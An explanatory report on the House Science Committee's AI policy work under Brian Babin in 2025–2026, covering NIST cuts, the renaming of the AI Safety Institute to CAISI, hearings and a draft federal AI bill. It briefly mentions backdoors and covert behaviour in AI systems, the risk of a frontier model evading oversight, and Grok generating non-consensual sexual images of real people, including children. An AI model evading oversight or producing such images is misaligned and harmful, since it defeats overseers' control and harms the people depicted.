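# The House Science Committee and AI policy under Brian Babin, 2025–2026

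## The House Science Committee, its leaders and its powers over AI

The US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, or House Science Committee, writes legislation for and oversees most civilian federal research agencies. These include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and education, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. They also include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. NIST houses the federal government's centre for testing AI models, so the committee has a good deal to do with AI safety.

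Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, has chaired the committee since January 2025. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, is its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The ranking member does not control the committee's agenda or subpoenas. Both hold these posts for the 119th Congress, which ends in January 2027.

### Babin, Lofgren and Obernolte

Babin chaired the House Science Committee's space subcommittee before he became chairman of the full committee. His district, the Texas 36th, includes NASA's Johnson Space Center, as Cama (2024) noted in *House GOP taps Brian Babin to lead Science Committee*. He took office in January 2015 after running a dental practice in Woodville, Texas, for 35 years, according to his official committee biography, *Chairman Brian Babin*. Nobody ran against him for the chairmanship, Axios (2024) reported. Republican term limits had forced his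 predecessor, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, to give up the chair, according to *119th Congress*, a profile of the committee by COSSA, a social science association.

Babin's earlier record on technology consists mostly of hearings on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, where he warned against burdening industry and local governments with rules and paperwork. In his statement on winning the chair, which the House Science Committee published, he kept the same emphasis, describing China as a growing threat and saying that red tape must not slow industry down, but he did not mention AI.

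Lofgren represents California's 18th district, which includes downtown and east San Jose and the farm towns to the south. She practised and taught immigration law, sat on the Santa Clara County Board of Supervisors for 14 years and won her House seat after the incumbent retired in 1994, according to the Office of Zoe Lofgren. She also serves on the Judiciary Committee. Before Babin became chair, she was Lucas's counterpart on the Science Committee and worked with him on AI bills. In a joint release from the House Science Committee in September 2024, she called the committee "an island of sanity" in Congress.

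Much of the detailed AI work falls to a third member, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He chairs the committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee, as his office announced in February 2025 in *Rep. Jay Obernolte Named Chairman of Key Science Subcommittee*, though some press reports wrongly call him chairman of the full committee. He is one of the few technologists in Congress. He founded a video game company at 20 and earned a master's degree in AI in 1997, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). He also sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and House Republicans elected him their policy chair in April 2026 (McCarthy and Hill, *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*, 2026).

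### What the committee can and cannot do

Obernolte's subcommittee covers NIST, NSF and OSTP. The House Science Committee's website lists artificial intelligence among the subcommittee's subjects. The rules the committee adopted in February 2025, printed in the Congressional Record as *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025), cover AI less directly, through computing, information technology and technical standards.

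Those rules give the chair control over nearly all of the committee's work. He calls the hearings, normally with a week's notice, and decides which bills the committee takes up. He must approve any investigation in the committee's name. He alone can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. He must notify the ranking member first and, where practicable, consult her a day ahead, but she cannot veto a subpoena. But minority members can insist on calling their own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, and the ranking member directs about a third of the committee's budget.

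Most oversight is less forceful than a subpoena. In a typical case from November 2026, Babin and a subcommittee chairman wrote to NIST's director about unreliable data in a programme for small manufacturers and asked for a briefing by 11 December, according to the House Science Committee. Such a letter is not binding, but agencies usually take it seriously because the chairman could follow it with a subpoena, which is one reason his letters carry more weight than the ranking member's.

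The committee's other main power is to write authorizations, which are laws that create or continue a programme and may set a ceiling on its spending. The money comes from appropriations, which a different committee writes in separate laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (2025) lists the appropriations committees among the many that share control of science policy. The Science Committee can therefore direct NIST to test AI models, but NIST may still lack the staff to do it.

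The committee also cannot regulate AI companies on its own. Commerce falls mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress, according to a May 2026 guide from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk. Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction includes the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. A bill to require AI developers to pass safety tests, or to override state AI laws, would almost certainly have to go through Energy and Commerce.

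Even within its own field, the committee controls only an early stage of lawmaking. A member introduces a bill and the House refers it to a committee. If the chair takes it up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The majority party's leaders then decide whether the House votes on it. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must approve the same text. When one chamber changes the other's bill, it goes back for another vote. The president then signs or vetoes it.

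This process is slow even for popular bills. The Science Committee approved a bipartisan weather forecasting bill in September 2025, but the Senate did not pass its own compromise version until November 2026. A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again in the next one. Members who want faster action therefore try to attach small bills to a large one that has to pass, most often the annual defence policy bill.

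### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

NIST is a research agency, and its standards for industry are voluntary because Congress has not given it the power to punish companies that ignore them. The standards are useful because they give companies, buyers and other agencies common definitions and test methods. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that the government cannot afford to have every department hire its own AI experts, so it makes sense to put them in one place.

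The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 and was meant to develop technical guidance on the risks of AI and fund outside research on AI safety, according to the Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The guidance was to cover red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, and voluntary standards for watermarking, which marks content as AI-made. AISI also worked with a consortium of more than 200 companies and organisations.

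The institute was short of money from the start, because the executive order provided none. Congress gave it $10 million in March 2024 while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, and a government technology fund added a one-time $10 million in July, FedScoop reported in *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*.

### What Babin inherited

The committee's first notable comment on AISI was a letter dated 14 December 2023, about six weeks after the executive order, in which Lucas and Lofgren warned NIST's director about how the institute would award research money. Four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, also signed, including Obernolte. The letter said that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not been through enough criticism by experts in the subject. Researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic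 definitions. Good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and the members did not want NIST to rush. They asked the agency to award the money openly, hold safety researchers to the same standards as other federally funded scientists, and brief the committee on its plans.

The letter shows that doubts on this committee about AI safety research were bipartisan and predated Babin's chairmanship. The members who signed it were not necessarily hostile to AISI, since they also praised NIST's work on trustworthy AI, and within a year most of them had backed bills to extend it.

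On 11 September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills, all by voice vote. One, the CREATE AI Act, would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Others dealt with AI education, guidance for small businesses and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The bill that mattered most for AISI was H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, which Obernolte introduced with Lucas, Lofgren and the Democrat Ted Lieu. It would have written into law an AI centre at NIST to measure what AI systems can do, develop methods for testing their safety and security, and study how they might endanger the economy or national security.

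The bill included several limits to keep the centre from becoming a regulator. It gave NIST no new enforcement powers and no power to force companies to share data. If a company shared information, no federal, state or local agency could use it to regulate that company. The centre would have closed after six years. The bill's backers included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), and these limits probably help explain their support.

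Lofgren co-sponsored the bill and called it strong, but she had two objections at the markup. The first was the name. The bill would have turned AISI into the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and she thought that dropping the old name would cause confusion at home and abroad. (The Trump administration dropped it anyway in June 2025, when AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI; a 2026 committee bill, H.R. 9363, would rename it yet again.)

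Her second objection was to the funding. The bill authorized $10 million for a single year, "subject to the availability of appropriations". Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that Britain and Canada were spending millions more on their own institutes, and she offered an amendment to remove the figure so that Congress could provide more. Lucas replied that $10 million was double what NIST had spent on all its AI work in the 2024 fiscal year, and that removing the figure would amount to a blank cheque. His number is hard to reconcile with the $10 million that Congress had given AISI alone that March, unless NIST had spent little of it by then. Stevens withdrew the amendment.

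Two weeks later the committee approved a tenth AI measure, H.R. 9720, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), again by voice vote. The bill would have required NIST to include AI flaws in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of security weaknesses in software and hardware. For incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system causes harm or is attacked, NIST would only have had to meet with companies, researchers and civil society groups to consider whether a voluntary tracking system was worth having. It would have reported to Congress within three years.

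Obernolte, a co-sponsor, argued that failures in AI systems could be especially disruptive because people understand them less well than ordinary software. But NIST was already struggling with its existing database. In February 2024, it temporarily stopped adding its usual analysis to new entries, which the database's manager blamed on budget cuts and flat staffing, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024).

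None of these AI bills became law. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* and *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* record no action on H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9720 after the committee votes. In November the September bills still looked like leading candidates for inclusion in the defence policy bill, according to Axios (2024), and Obernolte told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of his would move. Axios (2024) reported that the final defence text, which negotiators released in early December, left out NAIRR, and that a planned deal between House and Senate leaders on a wider AI package had failed.

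A few Senate Republicans had held out against the AI measures. The most important was Ted Cruz of Texas, the incoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, who saw the Senate's version of the AISI bill as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. He had earlier tried to replace it with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him, according to Axios (2024). After the November election he had little need for their support, because Republicans were about to control both chambers and the White House and had little reason to hurry through a deal with Democrats.

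Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, doubted that passing the bill would have changed much. Without more money, he told NOTUS, such a bill was "just noise". That seems too harsh, since a law would at least have given AISI a legal basis that a new president could not remove by revoking an executive order. But he was right that H.R. 9497 guaranteed the centre no money.

The committee also inherited the work of a separate House task force on AI. Speaker Mike Johnson had chosen Obernolte to lead it in February 2024, with Lieu as co-chair and twelve members from each party. The task force held 25 hearings and roundtables and delivered its report on 17 December, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). The report contains 66 findings and 85 recommendations, by the count in ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers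 Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), and discusses technical standards at length. One recommendation was to write NAIRR into law, according to the Augusta Free Press.

The report was not binding. Obernolte called it "a giant to-do list for future Congresses", starting with the one about to begin. One of his most urgent items was wider access to AI resources for academics and entrepreneurs, so that research would not happen only inside private companies. The CREATE AI Act, which was meant to widen that access, lapsed with the old Congress in January 2025.

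## 2025: Cuts at NIST, a renamed AI institute and the first AI hearings

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. AISI stayed open, but no law protected it. At the committee's first hearing of the year, on 5 February, Obernolte said of writing the institute into law, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). By the end of the month he had not introduced a new bill, and AISI's staff had reason to worry about their jobs. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican with a similar bill, was waiting to see what the administration wanted, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

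### Planned and actual job losses at NIST

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team under Elon Musk, was pushing agencies to dismiss probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and are easier to fire. Most of AISI's staff were on probation because the institute was new, Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

On 19 February, Axios reported in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) that NIST planned to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff running the chip subsidies. The plan would have removed about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure, but some of its sources said the number was not yet final. Fortune (2025) wrote that the AI Safety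 Institute seemed to be "effectively done for".

AISI, however, was spared when NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, according to Axios (2025). Of those dismissed, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Axios attributed AISI's survival to pressure from Congress, support in the technology industry and the technical skills of its staff. Young and two other Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had resisted gutting the agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group, also wrote to the administration in support of AISI, Axios reported in *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025). Musk's company xAI had signed a testing agreement with the institute under Biden.

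AISI's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. But at the end of that month the institute was still studying the national security risks of the most advanced models, and no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

The dismissals were a small part of NIST's losses in 2025. More than 700 people left that year and the workforce shrank by 17%, according to federal personnel data analysed in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 used the deferred resignation programme, which let employees resign and keep their pay for several months. The data show no completed layoffs through a formal reduction in force. Most of the others probably resigned or retired, some with the early-retirement and buyout offers that Cybersecurity Dive described.

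These figures do not give AISI's losses separately. They do show that the Information Technology Laboratory, the laboratory AISI works with most closely on standards, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). David Hawes, who manages the team that checks encryption products for government use, said it had shortened its queue "in spite of the loss" but would have done better with the people it had lost. Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said the cuts were forcing it to concentrate on fewer priorities, with emerging technologies near the top, so AI work was relatively well protected within a weakened agency.

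### The budget request and what Congress enacted

The White House proposed a further cut on 2 May 2025, asking Congress in its budget outline for the 2026 fiscal year to reduce NIST's funding by $325 million, or 28%. As Axios reported in *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025), the White House justified the cut by saying the money had supported a "radical climate agenda" and "environmental alarmism". The outline did not appear to address AISI.

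The detailed request gave a different account of the cut. More than half of it, $175 million, came from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers and has little to do with climate policy. The other $150 million came from research and related services. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), NIST said that smaller laboratory programmes would save money and let it concentrate on priorities such as AI and quantum technology. It proposed reducing or ending work on environmental measurement, but also on atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics and standards for health records. The laboratories would lose 556 positions, some of them already vacant.

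The submission contained no funding increase for any NIST programme. The administration gave AI priority only by offering to protect AI work from the cuts elsewhere at NIST.

Congress rejected most of the plan. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars, with changes from fiscal 2025 in brackets. Gates and Szakal (2026) presented these figures from NIST's budget office in *NIST Budget Update*.

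| | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and related services | 857.2 | 707.2 (−17.5%) | 843.9 (−1.5%) |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 (−100%) | 175.0 (no change) |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 (no change) | 37.0 (no change) |
| Facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 (no change) | 128.0 (+46%) |
| Earmarks | 0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Total | 1,156.9 | 831.9 (−28%) | 1,847.1 (+60%) |

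Nearly all of the 60% increase in NIST's total budget is earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, often in their own districts. Without earmarks, the budget rose by about 2%, and that extra money went to buildings while research funding fell slightly. Stine called the research figure "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

The administration's budget request would have removed 680 positions across NIST. Congress refused to cut the budget to match, but the agency still lost more than 700 people in 2025.

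### How Lofgren and Babin responded

Lofgren objected early and repeatedly. On 18 February she and two other Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to protect staff whose work affected public safety and national security. The letter dealt mainly with weather forecasters (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025).

Lofgren wrote to NIST's acting head, Craig Burkhardt, on 11 March. Agencies had to submit reorganisation plans two days later, and she asked for NIST's plan and a staff briefing on how the agency had drawn it up. She and three colleagues argued that Congress had provided money to pay these employees and that firing them broke the Impoundment Control Act, a 1974 law that limits the president's power to withhold funds. They also warned, in an argument Republicans might have been expected to share, that "China will fill any vacuum" if NIST retreats from international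 standards bodies (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025).

On 2 April Lofgren helped lead a third letter, which 19 more Democrats signed. It asked Lutnick to reinstate the dismissed employees and explain how further layoffs would affect NIST's part in writing international AI standards, according to the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney (2025), whose Maryland district includes NIST's main campus. None of the three letters mentioned AISI by name, and Lofgren had no power to enforce them with a subpoena.

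Babin defended the cost-cutting drive in general terms. At his first hearing as chairman, he did not comment on the disruption at science agencies, according to *New Republican Science Chair Sketches Priorities, Sidesteps Chaos from Funding Freezes* (Zhang, 2025). In a public interview on 25 February, he said he did not blame people for being nervous, but that voters had elected Trump to remove "waste, fraud and abuse" (Axios, 2025). He described DOGE's work as part of the president's "due diligence", according to *DOGE cuts to have long-term effects on U.S. science efforts, lawmaker says* (Axios, 2025).

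He also tried to reassure scientists. "We are not out to fire everyone in town," he said that month, and he called for careful review of the science agencies, according to *Vision for American Science and Technology (VAST) Report Release* (2025) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. FABBS thought the administration was doing the opposite of what he described.

In her own interview on 25 February, Lofgren said DOGE had just laid off some of the agencies' most promising scientists. She was willing to discuss reductions but wanted the administration to bring them to the committees that oversee the agencies. When Axios asked whether she had seen any Republicans stand up to Trump and Musk on science cuts, she answered, "Not yet." Two days later Axios reported the resistance from Republicans Young, Rounds and Moran, though they were objecting less openly than she wanted.

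Babin is not known to have commented publicly on the NIST dismissals in particular or to have asked the agency about them, so his view of them is unclear. He did question NIST on other matters. On 9 December 2025, for example, he and McCormick, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, gave Burkhardt ten days to answer questions about the agency's civil rights office (Babin and McCormick, 2025).

Babin commented most clearly on the budget request at a 7 May hearing on quantum technology, where he promised to review it "very thoroughly" and welcomed its level funding for quantum research. Witnesses were more direct about NIST. Charles Tahan of Microsoft called it "a jewel of the federal quantum ecosystem", and Celia Merzbacher, who runs an industry consortium, warned that cutting its budget would deprive companies of experts, according to FedScoop's *Quantum industry leaders voice support for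 NIST, other science agencies*.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The administration eventually kept AISI but renamed it. An early plan was to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

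CAISI kept much of AISI's job. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that CAISI would stay inside NIST and continue to develop guidelines, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, almost exactly the role that a Biden-era directive had given AISI.

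Lutnick added several tasks concerning foreign rivals. CAISI would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track how widely other countries' systems were used, and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to access or control software. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. AISI had also worked with allied governments, but it had put more emphasis on common rules.

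The list omitted other parts of AISI's original job. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* noted that in 2024 Kelly had described the institute's purpose as reducing the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarking. Lutnick did not mention watermarking or grants for outside research on AI safety, though he did not expressly forbid either.

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His statement did not define "demonstrable risks", and "such as" leaves room for others. Testers can check for all three of his examples by seeing whether a model helps someone break into a computer or make a weapon. It is less clear whether the phrase covers discrimination, or the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system. He did tell CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in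 adversaries' systems.

He justified the change by saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But AISI had no power to limit anyone. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure under "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation".

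Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) went further and described a turn toward national security and deregulation. Earlier events gave good reason to see the renaming as a downgrade. In February, Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and AISI's staff had not been invited to the summit. Senator Ted Cruz's office had said that AISI rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'"

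ARI's president, Brad Carson, took the opposite view. He welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said the next problem was to give CAISI enough money and authority, as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. ARI had lobbied to save the institute, so it had some interest in calling the result a success. But Carson was largely right about testing, which continued with the same companies in the same agency. The case for a downgrade is stronger on the range of risks, since the new list was narrower and gave more attention to China and other rivals.

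Neither Babin nor Lofgren appears to have commented publicly on the renaming at the time, although Lofgren had objected to a proposal for a new name in 2024.

### Hearings on DeepSeek, farm chemicals and nuclear power

The committee's first AI hearing of the year was about China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as some of the best American systems. Obernolte's subcommittee held the hearing, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, on 8 April (House Science Committee, *Opening Statements*; House Science Committee Democrats, *DeepSeek*, 2025).

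The witnesses were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank; Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies; Julia Stoyanovich of New York University; and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy. They warned members not to dismiss Chinese AI as imitation. According to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), they said that DeepSeek may have built on American work, but that Chinese firms were also making real advances and quickly releasing cheap, competitive models. Thierer (2025) made the point most bluntly, under the heading "China Has Caught Up". Allen, in *DeepSeek*, pointed to the Chinese technology company Huawei's progress in making AI chips.

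Members also worried that DeepSeek's app could collect contracts, financial records and other private data for the Chinese government to exploit, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. Experts' suggested remedies included more federal research, continued export controls and a national framework for AI, TechTarget reported.

At the hearing, Lofgren (2025) linked competition to the cuts. She reminded members that the committee had written several bipartisan AI bills in the previous Congress, when the threat to America's lead was already visible. She also criticised DOGE and said she feared further "substantial cuts" at NSF and NIST. Her point was reasonable, since experts at the hearing were asking for more federal research, but it did not show which programmes deserved the money.

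On 20 May the Environment Subcommittee held a hearing on AI in agrichemicals, the pesticides and other chemicals that farmers use on crops. Hill Heat's *AI and Agrichemicals* (2025) lists the witnesses as Brian Lutz of the seed and pesticide company Corteva, Daniel Swale of the University of Florida and Boris Camiletti of the University of Illinois. Lutz compared a pesticide molecule to a key that has to fit a particular target in a pest. He said AI can predict a protein's shape in seconds, which helps researchers design the key instead of relying on "randomness and chance", AgFunderNews reported in *Corteva*. Experts also cautioned that these gains depended on stable research funding and reliable data, according to Farms.com's *AI Innovation Boosts Farming Amid Risks* (2025).

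Babin raised China again at this hearing. In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, he warned of security threats from Chinese technology but said the United States would not win by "copying their playbook". He wanted more coordination across American science instead. Lofgren (2025) said her district grows much of the country's leafy greens, and credited its farm workers as well as its soil.

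In June the Energy Subcommittee held a hearing on how nuclear power could supply the data centres that run AI. Its chairman, Randy Weber of Texas, said in the *Opening Statement of Energy Subcommittee Chairman Randy Weber* that the hearing would also review the Energy Department's research on new reactors. Members and witnesses discussed small modular reactors, which are meant to be easier to build than conventional plants. Data centres' demand for electricity could double by 2030, according to estimates in ASME's *Energy Subcommittee Examines Nuclear Power for AI Infrastructure*. In his opening statement, Babin said the United States was ahead in AI but that its lead was "not guaranteed".

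These three hearings dealt with competition, a commercial use of AI and the electricity AI needs. AI safety testing was not the main subject of any of them.

When the administration published its AI Action Plan in July, Babin praised it in a committee statement for "streamlining regulations", strengthening infrastructure and promoting American-built AI. He said the plan would protect national security, but he did not mention NIST, CAISI or the testing of AI models. He also promised that the committee would work with the administration on "impactful legislation", without naming a bill.

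## December 2025 to June 2026: The AI Action Plan hearing and the ten AI bills

On 9 December 2025, Lofgren said at the launch of a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which she was helping to set up, that House Republicans had been "largely MIA" (missing in action) on AI since the Congress began (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, complained in the same release that Republicans had abandoned the bipartisan task force.

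Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey co-chaired the commission. Lofgren joined them because of her committee post, as did Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce. As a party body, the commission could not approve bills or issue subpoenas. It spent its first months consulting experts, and in May 2026 its co-chairs made a two-day trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. Some critics on the left thought the commission's leaders were too friendly to the industry. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) singled out Lofgren and Lieu as prominent opponents of bills to rein in large technology companies.

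Lofgren's charge was only partly fair. Babin's committee had held hearings on AI in 2025, and other Republicans had worked hard to stop states from regulating it, as Route Fifty noted in *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). But she had a good case on legislation. The new version of the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent, had sat in committee since March 2025, MeriTalk reported. Obernolte had still not introduced the bill on NIST's AI centre that he had promised for 2025.

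### The January hearing with Michael Kratsios

On 14 January 2026, Obernolte's subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP and a co-author of the AI Action Plan. In his prepared opening statement, which House Science Committee Republicans published, Babin warned about China's research espionage, AI-enabled cyberattacks and collection of Americans' private data. He said the plan would respond by giving CAISI and the Department of Homeland Security a larger role in protecting critical infrastructure. He also wanted the committee to work on "independent model evaluations", computing power for researchers, training and voluntary standards, and he expected to advance AI bills "in the coming weeks".

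His questions were friendly. He asked how AI would help the power grid, what the administration expected from its Genesis Mission programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and how revising NIST's guidance on AI risk would keep it neutral. Kratsios answered that NIST should stick to the science of measurement and stay out of politics.

The administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, with exports capped at half the volume sold to American customers. Babin did not ask about the decision, though it bore directly on his worries about China. Bill Foster, a physicist, asked whether China could use the chips to design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026).

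Lofgren spent much of her time on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Shortly before the hearing, Grok had generated thousands of sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. She also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged suicide and murder. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), Lofgren said that she supported the plan's goals but that it "only minimally addressed the risks of AI".

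She then asked Kratsios whether federal agencies were still using Grok under a September 2025 deal, and whether he had discussed the images with the president or the Justice Department. Kratsios said he had no part in buying software for agencies. He thought misuse called for accountability rather than blanket restrictions, and said agencies should remove employees who misused an AI tool. He did not address her objection that the government was paying a company that had let its customers make the images. She told him she was starting an investigation and invited Republicans to sign her letter, which she had shown Babin the day before.

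Other Democrats asked about the cuts at NIST. Haley Stevens said the agency was losing knowledge it needed for AI work. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a former OSTP official, asked why the government had fired more than 400 people there while recruiting technologists elsewhere. NIST had lost more people than that, but most of them seem to have resigned or retired. Kratsios said he did not know about the NIST dismissals, but he defended the general idea of reshaping agencies to fit their purpose. He had told Babin earlier that the administration had kept its proposed AI research funding steady while trying to shrink the budget.

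Kratsios said more about CAISI. Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for each administration to create its own AI testing body, and asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law. Kratsios called the centre "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" but did not explicitly say that Congress should. He wanted it to concentrate on standards, and later complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on testing a handful of the most advanced, or frontier, models. He said most businesses would use smaller models adapted to particular jobs, so NIST should develop methods that anyone could use to test them.

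Two exchanges covered subjects that the committee later addressed in amendments adopted in June. Foster said there were at least six competing standards for communication between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf). He urged Kratsios to have NIST bring the developers together, and Kratsios said his staff had just been discussing the same thing. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Kratsios thought the government should fund research on it but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms".

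### The dispute over state laws

The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans had tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium from a large budget bill. In December negotiators left a similar provision out of the defence policy bill, although House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz had pushed for it, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

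The president then acted without Congress. In a December executive order, he directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. He also told Kratsios and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, to propose legislation for a national framework. McKenzie (2026) reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* that the proposal was supposed to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI.

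Kratsios mainly argued that 50 sets of rules would favour the largest companies, since small ones could not afford to comply with them all. Lofgren called the order unconstitutional because it let the administration, rather than Congress, decide which state laws were too burdensome. She did not reject preemption in principle, but she objected to blocking state laws while Congress had nothing to put in their place. She said some California bills had gone too far and that the governor had been right to veto them.

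Obernolte's position was closer to hers than the exchange suggested. He wanted separate federal and state "lanes", with Congress first deciding which subjects belonged to the federal government. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also accepted that a meaningful national law should prevent chaos among the states, but he said Congress had passed only one of about 80 bipartisan proposals he credited to the AI task force.

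Babin's position is harder to establish. At the hearing he said only that "debates over specific AI policies will continue". On 18 February he and Obernolte asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and studies for Congress, to review federal and state laws that apply to AI, including general laws not written for AI. In their letter (House Science Committee Republicans, 2026), they cited the task force's recommendation for such a study but took no side on preemption. The committee Republicans' accompanying press release, *SST Leaders Request GAO Review of Federal and State AI Regulations*, referred to "an increasingly complex framework for AI innovation", which sounds more like Kratsios's concern than Lofgren's.

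On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Its federal safety rules would replace laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

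The rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to cover the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Twice a year, an outside auditor licensed by CAISI would check the developer's compliance. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day.

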